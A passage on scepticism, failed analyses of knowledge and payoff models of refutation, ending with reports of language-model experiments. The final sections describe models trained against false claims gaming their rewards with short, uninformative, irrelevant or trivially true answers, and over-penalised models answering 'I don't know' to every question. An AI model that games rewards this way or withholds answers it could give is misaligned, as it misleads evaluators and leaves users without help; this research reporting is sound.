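Scholars have proposed several solutions. Arcesilaus may have suspended judgement as a natural reaction to balanced arguments, without thinking that anyone ought to. He may have used his principles as working hypotheses, or found himself believing them while admitting that he couldn't justify them. Thorsrud favours a version of the working-hypothesis proposal, on which Arcesilaus accepted the principles provisionally as a basis for further inquiry. The surviving evidence is too thin and contradictory to decide between these proposals.

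In an earlier chapter, *Arcesilaus and Carneades*, Thorsrud suggests how a career of refutation could make someone a sceptic. After watching one person after another fail, Socrates might have come to expect that everyone would fail, and Arcesilaus apparently modelled himself on this Socrates. This is psychologically believable but much weaker as an inference, because a run of failures is better evidence about the next attempt than about all future attempts.

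A simple rule that goes back to the mathematician Laplace makes the difference clear. Suppose that before seeing any evidence we treat every possible rate of failure as equally likely. If n people out of n have failed, the probability that the next m will all fail is:

(n + 1) / (n + m + 1)

By Laplace's rule of succession, after Benson's 21 failures, the probability that the next person fails is 22/23, or about 96 per cent. The probability that the next hundred all fail is 22/122, or about 18 per cent. The rule is crude, and it treats the people Socrates questioned as a fair sample of everyone he might have questioned. A different starting assumption could give a much higher figure, but the sceptic would then have to defend that assumption.

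Thorsrud also describes a demanding standard that Arcesilaus would have found in Socrates, by which people know something only if no argument could undermine their grasp of it. Arcesilaus combined refutation with this standard and with the rule that it is wrong to settle for mere opinion. Someone content with fallible opinions could have heard the same arguments and still believed whatever seemed most likely.

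### Carneades

The Stoics objected that anyone who suspended judgement about everything would be unable to act. Carneades, who became head of the Academy some time before 155 BCE, answered that people can act on impressions that are persuasive without being certain. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Carneades* (2004), he thought an impression deserves more confidence the more checks it survives, although no amount of checking removes every chance of error.

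One of his examples is a man who sees a coiled object in a dark room and jumps over it, taking it for a snake. He turns back and notices that it isn't moving, which makes him doubt that it is a snake. But he remembers that snakes sometimes lie still in cold weather, so he prods it with a stick. When it still doesn't move, he concludes that it is a rope.

For Carneades, surviving a test can therefore count for more or less. Prodding the coil is a better test than looking at it, because a snake is more likely to reveal itself when prodded. Mayo's account of severe tests supports the same conclusion. Carneades also recommended checks for different kinds of error, such as whether an impression fits with one's other impressions, whether the light is good, and whether one is in a normal state of mind. How much checking to do depends on the time available and the stakes, just as people question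 more witnesses about a serious matter than about a trivial one.

Carneades' students disagreed about what he had meant. Clitomachus thought that a wise person would act on persuasive impressions without believing them. Philo of Larissa thought that a wise person would form opinions while accepting that they might be wrong. Carneades had argued for both positions on different occasions. Thorsrud sides with Philo, at least on practical matters, because it is hard to see how an impression could persuade someone who doesn't think it is even probably true. The man who prods the coil, for example, is trying to find out whether it really is a snake. Thorsrud's argument strongly supports Philo's position, but it is weaker evidence about what Carneades himself believed.

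Clitomachus and Philo inherited the same method and the same long record of refuted theses, yet Clitomachus rejected opinion and Philo allowed it. They disagreed about how much certainty a belief requires, and refuting more Stoic theses would not have settled that question.

Carneades's method is harder to apply to an analysis of knowledge. Most of his known examples concern everyday questions, such as whether to make a voyage or get married, and the man in the dark room could have fetched a lamp to check what he saw. Philosophers have no comparable way to check their verdicts, as Cummins complained.

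### From failed analyses to scepticism

The failed analyses of knowledge since 1963 suggest a modern version of the sceptic's argument, that every analysis so far has been refuted, so nobody can know what knowledge is. The strength of this argument depends partly on how likely philosophers were to have found the correct analysis by now, if there is one.

How strongly failed analyses support scepticism depends on how likely each one was to succeed. Suppose that twenty serious analyses of knowledge have failed. If a correct analysis exists, and each proposal independently had a 1 per cent chance of being it, the chance that all twenty would fail was 0.99^20, or about 82 per cent. Someone who began with even odds that knowledge has an analysis should now be only 55 per cent confident that it has none. If each proposal had a 20 per cent chance, that person should be 99 per cent confident. Nobody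 knows whether 1 or 20 per cent is closer to the truth. Logicians had good reason not to give up after Ackermann's counterexample of 1928, since Church and Turing proposed a lasting analysis eight years later.

Even if we were sure that knowledge has no analysis, we would not have to be sceptics. In *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000), Williamson argued that we should not expect one. Everything red is coloured, but any condition we could add to "coloured" to get "red" would already mention redness. In the same way, knowledge requires truth, but it need not consist of truth plus other conditions. On this view, the long series of failed analyses is unsurprising, and people can still recognise knowledge, as they recognise red things. They can also learn general facts about it, such as that nobody knows a falsehood.

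The counterexamples create a problem for a thorough sceptic. A philosopher who uses Smith's case to refute the original analysis claims to know that Smith lacks knowledge. If nobody could know such things, nobody could know that the analysis had failed, and the sceptic could no longer rely on the premise that all the analyses so far were refuted. A sceptic can avoid this problem by claiming only that nobody can know an analysis to be correct, but that claim doesn't threaten most of our knowledge.

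In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Wittgenstein suggested a different explanation for why definitions fail. He asked his readers to look at board games, card games, ball games and children's games and see whether they all have anything in common. Many involve competition, but patience doesn't. Chess takes a kind of skill that ring-a-ring-a-roses doesn't. He found overlapping similarities, which he compared to those between members of a family, who may share a build, an eye colour or a walk without all having any one feature in common. Philosophers call this family resemblance. Craig's good informants are similar in that they may lack some of the typical features.

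A small example shows how definitions of such a concept could fail one after another. Suppose that an activity is a game if it has at least three of four features: rules, competition, skill and amusement. The stressed professional's poker lacks amusement, patience lacks competition, snakes and ladders lacks skill, and a snowball fight lacks rules, but each has the other three features. As in the toy problem about Ana, there are 81 definitions that require, forbid or ignore each feature. A definition that includes all four games must ignore every feature, so it counts everything as a game, including sleeping. The five verdicts that these four activities are games and that sleeping is not therefore refute all 81 definitions.

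Someone who had tried only those 81 might conclude that games can't be defined, although "at least three of the four" is an exact definition that fits every case in the example. Wittgenstein would probably have rejected any fixed threshold for real games, since people can extend the concept as they invent new ones. Others think he gave up too early. In *The Grasshopper* (1978), Bernard Suits defined playing a game, roughly, as voluntarily trying to overcome unnecessary obstacles. Golfers could carry the ball to the hole, but they agree to hit it there with clubs. Ring-a-ring-a-roses looks like a counterexample, unless we say it is really a kind of dance.

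The method could also be responsible for the failures. If some of the verdicts on cases are mistaken, as Williamson warns they may be, philosophers who insist on matching all of them will reject the correct analysis along with the others. It would then be unsurprising that every analysis had failed, even if one of them was correct.

Another refuted analysis would not help us choose among these explanations, because they all lead us to expect one, but other evidence might help. If Williamson is right, theories that treat knowledge as basic should explain action and assertion better than theories that try to analyse it in terms of belief. If knowledge is a family resemblance concept, people's verdicts should depend on how many of the typical features a case has, and no single feature should be common to all clear cases. If the verdicts are mistaken, psychologists should be able to find the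 heuristic behind them that Williamson asked for.

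## What a system penalised only for refuted claims would say

Clitomachus and Philo drew different conclusions from the same refutations. What people say after repeated refutations depends partly on what they gain by being right and lose by being wrong. An epistemologist who fears public refutation can publish a bold analysis of knowledge, a cautious one, one that no case could contradict, or nothing at all. Scoring also affects what an AI system says, even if the system fears nothing, because training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more common.

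### A small model

The numbers in this model are made up for illustration. Suppose a proposer (a person, a school or an AI system) has four options. Content runs from 0, for an analysis compatible with every case, to 1.

- **Bold.** "Knowledge is true belief caused by the fact believed" gives definite answers about a great many cases. Its content is 0.9, and it has a 50 per cent chance of surviving the critics.
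- **Patched.** The proposer adds clauses for some awkward cases and declines to answer for others. The content falls to 0.4, and the chance of survival rises to 80 per cent.
- **Empty.** "Knowledge is whatever meets the conditions for knowledge" is certain to survive and has no content.
- **Silent.** The proposer offers no analysis.

The last three columns of the table give the proposer's average score under three ways of scoring.

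| Option | Chance of survival | Content | Refutation costs 1, nothing else counts | Refutation costs 1, survival earns 1 | Refutation costs L, survival earns the content |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | 0.5 | 0.9 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.45 − 0.5L |
| Patched | 0.8 | 0.4 | −0.2 | 0.6 | 0.32 − 0.2L |
| Empty | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Silent | – | – | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If a refuted claim loses a point and nothing else affects the score, the best possible score is zero. A proposer can get it by staying silent, as a sceptic would, or by offering a platitude. The penalty therefore discourages substantive claims but gives no reason to prefer silence to a platitude. A small deduction for either one, say 0.1, would make the other the better choice.

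If each surviving claim also earns a point, a philosopher who wrote no books, like Arcesilaus, would score nothing, while the empty analysis would get full marks. So would the claim that nobody can know what knowledge is, because it is compatible with every verdict on Smith, James or Henry.

The bold analysis can score highest only if a surviving claim earns credit for its content. It then beats the patched analysis when 0.45 − 0.5L is greater than 0.32 − 0.2L, or when L is below about 0.43. The patched analysis scores highest from there up to L = 1.6. Above 1.6, both scores are negative, and silence and an empty claim again tie for the highest score. So whether penalising refutation produces scepticism, hedging or bold theories depends on how the scoring treats silence and content.

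The 50 per cent in the model is the bold analysis's chance of surviving its critics, which may be much higher than its chance of being true. Suppose it has a 20 per cent chance of being true, and critics find a counterexample to a false analysis 62.5 per cent of the time. It then survives half the time (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.375 = 0.5), and proposing it beats silence if L is below 0.9. If critics caught every false analysis, its chance of survival would drop to 20 per cent, and proposing it would beat silence only if L were below 0.225. Better critics make survival stronger evidence of truth, but they also discourage people from proposing bold analyses unless the penalty for refutation falls.

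### The refuter's reward

People who are rewarded for refuting others have different incentives. Suppose a refuter earns 1 for each success and loses nothing by failing. Attacking the bold analysis then earns 0.5 on average, attacking the patched one 0.2, and attacking the empty one nothing. Refuters therefore do best when others make bold claims, but they never need to make one themselves. Someone who could play both roles, as the leaders of the sceptical Academy did, would do well to refute everyone else and propose nothing.

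Failed attacks usually waste something, if only time. If each one lowers the refuter's payoff by 0.3, attacking the bold analysis still earns 0.35 on average, but attacking the patched one loses 0.04. Refuters would leave the patched analysis alone, and it would survive because nobody was testing it.

If refuters lose nothing by submitting a bad counterexample, they should submit every strange story they can think of, including the "fool's counterexamples" that Williamson warns about. A judge could penalise them for mistaken counterexamples, but would need some way to discover the mistakes.

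Refuting can also become an end in itself. In *Proofs and Refutations (I)*, Lakatos (1963) presents the history of a mathematical theorem as a classroom conversation. One pupil, Alpha, is very good at finding counterexamples. Another, Beta, complains that Alpha always stops there, as if refutations satisfied all his intellectual needs.

### Believing truth and shunning error

In the model, missing a truth and believing a falsehood are different kinds of failure. William James drew this distinction in *The Will to Believe* (1896), arguing that "Believe truth!" and "Shun error!" are separate rules that can conflict. Someone who avoids the false belief B may still not believe the truth A, because they may believe C or D, which are just as false, or nothing at all.

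James was answering the mathematician William Clifford, who thought it wrong to believe anything on insufficient evidence. James compared Clifford to a general who tells his soldiers to stay out of battle forever rather than risk a single wound. In his view, a sceptic also takes a risk, because he chooses the chance of losing a truth over the chance of believing an error.

*Jamesian epistemology formalised* (2015) turns these rules into a way of scoring beliefs, in which all the value comes from having accurate beliefs and not having inaccurate ones. In a simple version, a true belief earns R, a false one costs W, and suspending judgement scores zero. If a claim has probability p of being true, believing it is better than suspending judgement when:

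p > W / (R + W)

If a true belief is as good as a false one is bad, a claim is worth believing whenever it is more likely true than false. If a false belief is nine times as bad as a true one is good, the claim must be more than 90 per cent likely. If a true belief has no value, no probability is high enough, because believing even a certain truth is no better than suspending judgement. A system penalised only for refuted claims is in a similar position, because it gains nothing when a claim survives. Even a claim that is certain to survive is no better for it than making no claim.

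Nobody has shown that one ratio of W to R is correct. James thought the choice expressed our feelings about being duped. Pettigrew (2021), in *Epistemic Risk and the Demands of Rationality*, argues that many bodies of evidence permit a wide range of rational degrees of belief, because rational people can differ in their attitudes to epistemic risk. If something similar is true of proposing theories, whoever sets the penalty for refutation is making a choice that evidence about knowledge could not settle. If a heavy penalty makes the system silent, they should not treat that silence as a discovery about philosophy.

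James recommended boldness only for some questions. He thought we can wait for evidence on most scientific questions, and he saw no harm in lacking a theory of the newly discovered X-rays. One could say the same about the analysis of knowledge, since a farmer can manage without one. But James was talking about what to believe. He thought indifference was much less useful for making discoveries, and said the best investigator combines an eager interest in one side of a question with an equally keen fear of being deceived. A field could follow both parts of his advice by rewarding people for proposing theories they do not yet fully believe.

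### Paying for content

A person could obey both of James's rules by believing only that two and two are four. James accepted that such truths are certain but said that by themselves they give us no information about concrete reality. To discourage platitudes, a reward has to depend on how informative a claim is.

Beginning with his first book, *Gambling with Truth*, the American philosopher Isaac Levi treated inquiry as a search for new information that is free of error. Inquirers therefore have to decide whether extra information is worth the added risk of being wrong (Olsson 2006, *The Pragmatism of Isaac Levi*). For Levi, the value of information included its logical strength, simplicity and explanatory power. He also thought that these aims belong to inquiry itself and do not reduce to practical ones, such as protecting a reputation.

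Levi's account also explains when it is reasonable to retreat to a weaker position. Suppose one philosopher accepts the causal theory of knowledge and another accepts the defeasibility theory. To investigate together without begging the question, they can fall back on what both believe, for example that knowledge requires true belief and that Smith lacks knowledge. Each gives up information, and Levi thought they should give up only as much as they must to reach agreement. Someone who cared only about avoiding refutation would have no reason to keep the remaining claims.

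Popper valued content too, although it makes a theory less likely to be true. The toy problem about Ana's last train, which had sixteen kinds of case, shows this trade-off. Suppose a proposer can commit to verdicts on as many kinds as they like, and each verdict independently has a 95 per cent chance of surviving. The chance that every verdict survives is 0.95^16, or 44 per cent, if they commit to all sixteen, and 81 per cent if they commit to four. Let content be the share of the sixteen kinds that the proposer covers, and suppose that one mistake refutes the whole analysis and brings a penalty of L.

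| Cost of refutation (L) | Number of verdicts with the best average score |
|---|---|
| Below 0.25 | 16 |
| 0.5 | 11 or 12 |
| 1 | 3 or 4 |
| Above about 1.19 | 0 |

The proposer's confidence in each verdict is the same in every row, but the analysis gives fewer verdicts as the penalty rises. With a penalty of 1, a philosopher who is 95 per cent sure of each of sixteen verdicts should leave out at least twelve of them.

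If a system rewards content, a proposer can earn more reward by adding irrelevant claims. "Knowledge is justified true belief, and the Eiffel Tower is made of iron" rules out more than the analysis alone does, at almost no extra risk of refutation. Levi's other two standards help, since the addition makes the analysis less simple and explains nothing about knowledge. But somebody has to judge simplicity and explanatory power, because counting refutations doesn't measure either.

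### Criticising what nobody can refute

Popper thought that an irrefutable theory could still have value. Botha (1986), in *"Bewitching" or Confusing Metaphysics?*, describes his view that philosophical theories such as determinism and idealism are irrefutable but still open to rational criticism. A philosophical theory tries to solve a problem, so a critic can ask whether it succeeds, whether it does better than its rivals, and whether it has only moved the difficulty elsewhere.

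For example, no experience could refute the claim that the world is my dream. Popper thought that David Hume reluctantly reached a similar view because he assumed that all knowledge comes down to sense impressions. A critic can argue that this assumption gives a poor account of how people learn, and that better accounts don't lead to idealism. That would remove Hume's reason for idealism without refuting it.

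The same approach rules out "knowledge is whatever meets the conditions for knowledge". This definition doesn't explain why Ana knows that the train has left and Smith doesn't know about the coins, which was the problem to be solved. A judge who asked whether it solved that problem would give it no credit, even though it has never been refuted.

Botha objects that Popper still needs a standard for telling good irrefutable theories from bad ones. Critics use their own philosophical framework to judge whether a theory solves its problem, and people with other frameworks may disagree. This is a problem for assessing a theory like determinism, but much less so for a platitude, which solves no problem on anyone's view.

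Crediting claims only for the observable cases they currently rule out is also risky, because it can undervalue ideas that become testable later. Popper's examples of metaphysical ideas that eventually became part of testable science include atomism, the view that everything consists of tiny indivisible particles. The ancient atomists would have earned very little credit under this rule.

### Four kinds of hedge

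Philosophers rarely defend a bare platitude. They usually start with an analysis that has content and add a phrase that may remove some or all of that content.

According to a familiar analysis of colour, a thing is red if and only if it would look red to normal observers in normal conditions. The analysis needs the words "in normal conditions" because a white wall looks red under a red lamp. If they mean daylight, anyone can test the analysis by taking a sample to a window. But if they mean whatever conditions make things look the colour they are, the analysis is circular and no sample could refute it.

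Causal theories of action hold that people do something intentionally when their beliefs and desires cause them to do it. In 1973 Donald Davidson, who defended such a theory, described a climber holding another man on a rope. The climber wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and realises that letting go would achieve this. The thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. His belief and desire cause his hand to open, but he does not let go intentionally. A defender of the theory can exclude the case by requiring the belief and desire to cause the action "in the right way", but this leaves the right way unspecified, and Davidson doubted that anyone could specify it.

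Goldman's causal theory of knowledge used a similar phrase, requiring an "appropriate" causal connection between the fact and the belief. But Goldman made his theory refutable by listing the appropriate processes, including perception and memory. Henry sees a real barn and forms his belief by perception, so Goldman could not simply say that the connection was inappropriate.

A definition that contains a vague term can avoid refutation if its defender chooses what the term means after hearing the verdict on a case. Suppose that knowledge is defined as true belief formed in a way that would not easily have misled the person. If critics insist that Henry knows there is a barn, a defender can say that the façades were too far away to mislead him easily, and if they insist that he doesn't know, the defender can say that the façades were close enough.

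A proposer can also exclude each awkward case by name. This looks more honest than using a vague term because each exception is explicit, but a list that keeps growing may eventually protect a theory from any refutation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Popper thought Marxism began with real predictions and became irrefutable when its supporters added assumptions to explain why those predictions had failed.

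### Exceptions to Euler's formula

Lakatos's classroom shows what can go wrong with a list of exceptions even in mathematics. The class is discussing polyhedra, solids with flat faces, such as cubes and pyramids. If V is the number of corners, E the number of edges and F the number of faces, Leonhard Euler's formula is:

V − E + F = 2

A cube has 8 corners, 12 edges and 6 faces, and 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. But for a solid shaped like a picture frame, with a hole through the middle, the same calculation gives 0.

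A pupil called Delta responds to each such case by redefining "polyhedron" to exclude the offending solid. Lakatos calls this monster-barring. Beta instead admits that the original claim was false and states the exceptions, which Lakatos calls exception-barring. Beta confidently announces that the formula holds for all polyhedra without cavities or tunnels. The teacher then mentions twin tetrahedra, two triangular pyramids joined only along an edge or at a corner, for which the result is 3. Beta apologises and adds another exception.

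The teacher asks how Beta can know that the list is complete. Real mathematicians made the same mistake. In 1812–13, Simon Lhuilier published a list of exceptions that he and his editor both thought was complete. It omitted the twin tetrahedra, which nobody noticed for another twenty years.

So Beta retreats to the seemingly safe claim that the formula holds for convex polyhedra, which have no dents or holes. The teacher replies that this may be both too cautious and not cautious enough. It is certainly too cautious, because the formula also holds for an L-shaped block, which has a dent. The block has 12 corners, 18 edges and 8 faces, and 12 − 18 + 8 = 2. Beta also can't rule out an exception among the convex solids. Another pupil, Gamma, suggests a cylinder, which has no corners, two circular edges and three faces, and so gives 0 − 2 + 3 = 1. Whether a cylinder counts as a polyhedron is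 a separate question.

The teacher looks at why the formula holds. The proof starts by imagining the solid as a hollow rubber surface, cutting out one face and stretching the rest flat. This works for a cube but not for a picture frame, so the teacher restricts the formula to polyhedra that can pass this step. This explains why the frame is an exception, includes the L-shaped block that Beta had given up, and applies to solids nobody has thought of yet. The teacher doesn't claim the restriction makes the theorem certain, since another step of the proof might fail.

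Philosophers rarely prove their analyses of knowledge, but they can explain them. If a philosopher can explain why inferring a belief from a falsehood prevents Smith from knowing, the explanation should also show which other inferences prevent knowledge. A clause that merely excludes Smith's case does not show this.

### Telling good qualifications from empty ones

Distrusting all hedged claims would mean distrusting much of science. Economists, biologists and psychologists often qualify their generalisations with *ceteris paribus*, or "other things being equal". The philosopher Jerry Fodor insisted that such generalisations are informative as well as hedged, though he admitted that explaining how they can be both would be a long story.

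Some claims with these qualifications are easy to test. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ceteris Paribus Laws* gives the example that, other things being equal, more alcohol in a driver's blood makes an accident more likely. Here "other things being equal" means comparing drivers who differ in how much they have drunk but not in other relevant ways. If a large and careful comparison found that the drunker drivers had no more accidents, we would have good reason to doubt the claim.

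A claim that something happens unless something else interferes is harder to test. A thread breaks if we hang too heavy a weight on it, unless a magnet or something else holds the weight up, and nobody can list everything that might. Earman, Roberts and Smith, in *Ceteris Paribus Lost*, argue that adding "ceteris paribus" can make an otherwise unproblematic claim untestable. Whenever a thread held, someone could say that something must have interfered. Earman and Roberts, in *Ceteris Paribus, There Is No Problem of Provisos*, add that nobody has given an acceptable account of how to save ceteris paribus laws from triviality.

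*Other Things Being Equal* answers that anyone who asserts such a law must be able to explain its apparent exceptions by citing real interfering factors. A magnet is a good explanation because we can detect it with a compass, without mentioning the thread. "Something interfered" is not an explanation until somebody finds what interfered. The philosophers Paul Pietroski and Georges Rey similarly treat a hedged law as a commitment to explain its exceptions case by case.

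Explaining the exceptions is not quite enough. Consider the claim that, other things being equal, balls conduct electricity. A wooden ball doesn't, but the structure of wood explains this, and we can study wood without mentioning balls. The claim is still silly, because being a ball has nothing to do with conducting electricity, as we can show by comparing balls with blocks of the same material. So a good qualification needs exceptions that we can identify independently, and the property the claim cites must make a difference when those exceptions are absent.

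Open-ended phrases can meet this standard. *Who's Afraid of Ceteris-Paribus Laws?* gives the example of a claim that only aristocrats were commissioned officers in the eighteenth-century British navy, unless a man was an aristocrat's protégé, or there was fraud, or he had shown special gallantry as an ordinary sailor, "or something like that". The last phrase is vague, but the examples before it give it some meaning. It would cover a man who won his commission by rescuing an admiral. If historians found that the navy had regularly commissioned shopkeepers' sons by open examination, nobody could reasonably count that as "something like that".

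A practical test of an analysis is to describe a case to people who have not heard the disputed verdict and ask them whether the qualification applies. They could tell whether a colour sample was in daylight, or whether perception produced Henry's belief, but they would have more trouble with the climber. If they can decide whether his nerves caused his hand to open "in the right way" only by first deciding whether he let go intentionally, the phrase adds nothing to the theory. If they can decide by comparing him with ordinary cases of action, and they mostly agree, the phrase has some content even though nobody has defined it.

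Popper also required that any assumption added to save a theory make it more testable. By the 1820s astronomers had noticed that Uranus was not moving as Newton's theory predicted. Urbain Le Verrier later calculated where an unknown planet would have to be, instead of saying that the theory held unless something interfered. In 1846 Johann Galle looked in that position and found Neptune. Le Verrier's assumption protected Newton's theory, but it also gave astronomers a new way to prove him wrong, because they could check whether the planet was there.

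Even a good qualification may change the kind of claim a philosopher is making. "Normally, a person with a justified true belief has knowledge" is probably true, and we could test it by checking ordinary cases. But an analysis is supposed to cover every possible case, including Smith's. A philosopher who adds "normally" has replaced the analysis with a generalisation about common cases, and still has to explain what Smith lacks.

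## What language models do when definitions are repeatedly challenged

Epistemologists have spent decades attacking and amending analyses of knowledge. Language models can complete thousands of rounds of objection and repair in one experiment, so we can see how definitions change when they are revised only in response to counterexamples. Drucker and Mahowald ran such an experiment, the Counterexample Game, on 20 concepts, including friend, expert, lying and forgiving.

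### Fifty rounds of repair

Drucker, a philosopher, wrote a short starting definition for each concept, such as "a person you like who also likes you" for a friend. One instance of a language model then attacked the definition and another repaired it. The repairing model had instructions not to change the subject, make the definition trivial or merely list exceptions.

In one version of the game, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.0 Flash took turns at random in 120 chains of 50 rounds each, or 6,000 rounds in all. In the other, Claude Opus 4.5 played both roles for ten rounds at a time, or 1,200 rounds in all. Opus 4.5 also judged the results of both versions.

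In the mixed chains, the judge's scores for accuracy rose a little over the first two rounds and then stopped rising. The definitions kept growing, from an average of 11 words to 95 over 50 rounds, and their conciseness scores fell from 4.9 to 1.7 out of 5. Over the same period, the share of counterexamples that the judge accepted as valid fell from 48 per cent to 9 per cent.

The judge rated the final definitions no more accurate than those from round 2, even though the last pair of figures shows they were about five times less likely to meet a valid counterexample. A score out of 5 is crude and may have missed some improvement. Still, the most likely explanation is that the models found a 95-word definition harder to attack, whether or not it was right.

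Most of the repairs also responded to invalid counterexamples. The judge rated only 21 per cent of the counterexamples in the mixed chains as valid, and 36 per cent of those that Opus produced against its own definitions. One definition of "neighbour" required people to live close together, and the counterexample was a rural family whose nearest neighbour might be two miles away. A philosopher could reply that two miles is close in the countryside, but the repairing model had instructions to revise the definition, so it had little opportunity to defend it. The definitions were overfitted to counterexamples far less reliable than those philosophers normally have.

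The true share of valid counterexamples is probably lower still. Drucker, Mahowald and three graduate students in philosophy judged 60 counterexamples from the early rounds of the Opus chains. They accepted 32 per cent on average, while Opus accepted 60 per cent. For example, Opus accepted children's make-believe as a game without fixed rules, citing developmental psychologists and game theorists, but four of the five people denied that it was a game. The people often disagreed among themselves too. Three accepted that a mother who says "You left the milk out again" fits the definition of accusing they were given without actually accusing her child, and two did not. Opus still agreed with the majority of the human judges on 68 per cent of the items, about as often as two of those judges agreed with each other.

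### Conditions that come and go

Definitions of some concepts kept changing. In the Opus chains, the requirement that an expert understand principles, not just have knowledge, appeared or disappeared about four times in ten rounds. By contrast, nearly every definition of forgiving required the person to give up resentment.

When a repair removes a condition that an earlier repair added, the old counterexample may work again. The definition at the end of a chain may therefore handle the latest counterexample but fail one from six rounds earlier. In half of the chains, the model could see the full history, which might have helped it avoid this problem, but the share of valid counterexamples was almost the same as in the other half.

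The experiment supports the prediction that repeated refutation produces patches. The later definitions read increasingly like lists of special cases, although the instructions forbade mere lists of exceptions. The models did not become sceptics or retreat into vagueness, partly because the rules required a nontrivial definition every time. This excluded silence and empty claims, the options that do best in the payoff model when refutation is heavily penalised.

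The results have other limitations. The models received no reward, so nothing made them more likely to repeat a successful defence. They may simply favour long answers, as language models often do, and a model judged most of the results. No people played the game under the same conditions, so we don't know whether philosophers would do better in 50 hurried rounds. Newer models might also do better.

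### Training models to avoid false claims

The nearest evidence about training comes from attempts to stop language models from hallucinating, or stating falsehoods. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that models guess because most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess can raise a model's score but never lower it. They recommend penalising errors, but note that a model could avoid all errors by answering "I don't know" to everything.

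Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, used a reward much like a refutational signal. A second model checked each answer against web documents. An answer scored 1 if the check found no contradiction and 0 otherwise, so "I don't know" scored 1.

They trained two versions of Qwen3, an open model. Before training, the larger one made an average of 30.0 claims when asked for a biography, of which 8.8 were correct. Afterwards it made 13.6, of which 8.6 were correct. The number of false claims fell by about three-quarters, while the number of correct ones barely changed. On a set of short factual questions, the trained model answered "I don't know" 55 per cent of the time, and the share of correct answers among the rest rose from 22 to 40 per cent. When required to answer every question, it did as well as before, so the training had not erased its knowledge.

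This result is much better than the payoff model would suggest for a reward that ignores content. The answers kept their content because the training also penalised the language model for departing too far from its original behaviour, which included giving informative answers. When Chen, Asai and colleagues weakened that penalty, the language model earned its reward with short, uninformative answers.

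Other rewards led to different evasions. When the reward was the percentage of claims that the documents did not contradict, the model added accurate but less relevant claims. When the reward was the percentage of claims that the documents supported, the model tended to produce trivially true general statements.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, rewarded long answers only if the documents supported every claim, and deducted a little for thin answers. On one test, a small Qwen3 model fell from 16.6 to 8.0 claims per answer and declined to answer about 30 per cent of the questions. The researchers describe very brief answers as an "evasive strategy". They then tried rewarding the model for making as many claims as it had before training. Its answers became longer again, but they were less accurate than under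 any other reward the researchers compared.

### Does rewarding detail help?

In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) tested several rewards on a small Llama model. The table gives averages over six sets of questions. The last column shows how often a separate model preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

| What the training rewarded | Share of claims that were correct | Correct claims per answer | New answer preferred |
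|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | – |
| Accuracy | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Accuracy and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Accuracy and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| Accuracy, relevance and a little detail | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |

The researchers warn that rewarding accuracy alone makes answers shorter and less detailed, but in this comparison the number of correct claims rose. Their accuracy formula may be part of the reason. An answer with F correct claims out of T scored F/(T + 1), so a single correct claim scored 1/2, while nineteen correct claims with no errors scored 19/20. The researchers added the 1 to avoid division by zero, but it also rewarded the model for making more correct claims.

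Adding a reward for detail made answers worse even though they contained more correct claims, because many of the extra claims had little to do with the question. In an early experiment, when a model was asked who Leon Wildes was, it replied that he was an immigration attorney and then listed many facts about immigration law. Rewarding detail helped once the training also rewarded relevance, but a model had to judge relevance by comparing whole answers, because counting errors and claims was not enough.

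### Penalties that produce silence

*Honesty over Accuracy* (Mohamadi, Wang and Li, 2025) varied the penalty for a wrong answer from 0 to 20 points, while a correct answer earned 1 point and "I don't know" earned 0. The larger the penalty, the more confident a model should be before it answers, as in the scoring of beliefs based on James's rules.

Researchers trained a small model on logic puzzles about people who always lie or always tell the truth. Without a penalty for wrong answers, it answered every puzzle and was wrong about 15 per cent of the time. With penalties from 1 to 5, it was wrong less than 2 per cent of the time, and the puzzles it declined were mostly hard ones. With a penalty of 20, it answered "I don't know" to every puzzle.

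That silence was more cautious than the penalty justified. A model trained with a penalty of 10 averaged 0.56 points per puzzle when scored with a penalty of 20, while the silent model scored 0. Both started from the same model, so the silent one could have learned to do much better. Smaller incentives can work well. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a moderate reward for "I don't know" can greatly reduce wrong answers without a severe loss of accuracy, especially in larger models.

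Mohamadi and colleagues also told 11 leading models about the penalties without training them. Even when the penalty for a mistake was 100 points, the models typically declined fewer than 1 per cent of the questions and got more than 10 per cent wrong. A model's response to an instruction may therefore be a poor predictor of what it would do after training, which is another reason to be cautious about drawing conclusions from the Counterexample Game.

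Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action*, explain how training can overshoot. Suppose a model answers a question with probability p. The pressure that the reward puts on its tendency to answer is proportional to:

p(1 − p)

This is 0.25 when the model answers half the time, but only about 0.001 when it answers one time in a thousand. A model that has almost stopped answering is rarely rewarded for a right answer, so it has little chance to learn that answering would increase its reward. The usual penalty for departing from the original behaviour shrinks by the same factor and no longer moves the model back toward that behaviour. If the model's tendencies to answer hard and easy questions are linked, losses on the hard questions can make it stop answering both.

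The researchers tested this on a mixture of easy and hard questions, chosen so that answering all of them would lose points. When required to answer, the model got 500 of the easy questions right at least 94 per cent of the time. Within ten steps of training, its typical probability of answering these questions fell from almost 1 to less than 0.01. When the researchers removed the rewards and penalties for the hard questions, the model kept answering the easy ones. A larger model also stopped answering within ten steps, but it started again after more than 6,000 steps.

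Che and colleagues' remedy is to make the model answer every question and state its confidence during training, and to withhold doubtful answers only afterwards. The score for confidence is 1 − (Y − c)², where c is the stated confidence and Y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. This rewards accurate confidence, but used alone it can also reward a model for getting worse at answering. A model that is right 40 per cent of the time and states a confidence of 0.4 averages 0.76, while one that is right 10 per cent of the time and states 0.1 averages 0.91. Che and colleagues therefore add a reward for correct answers.

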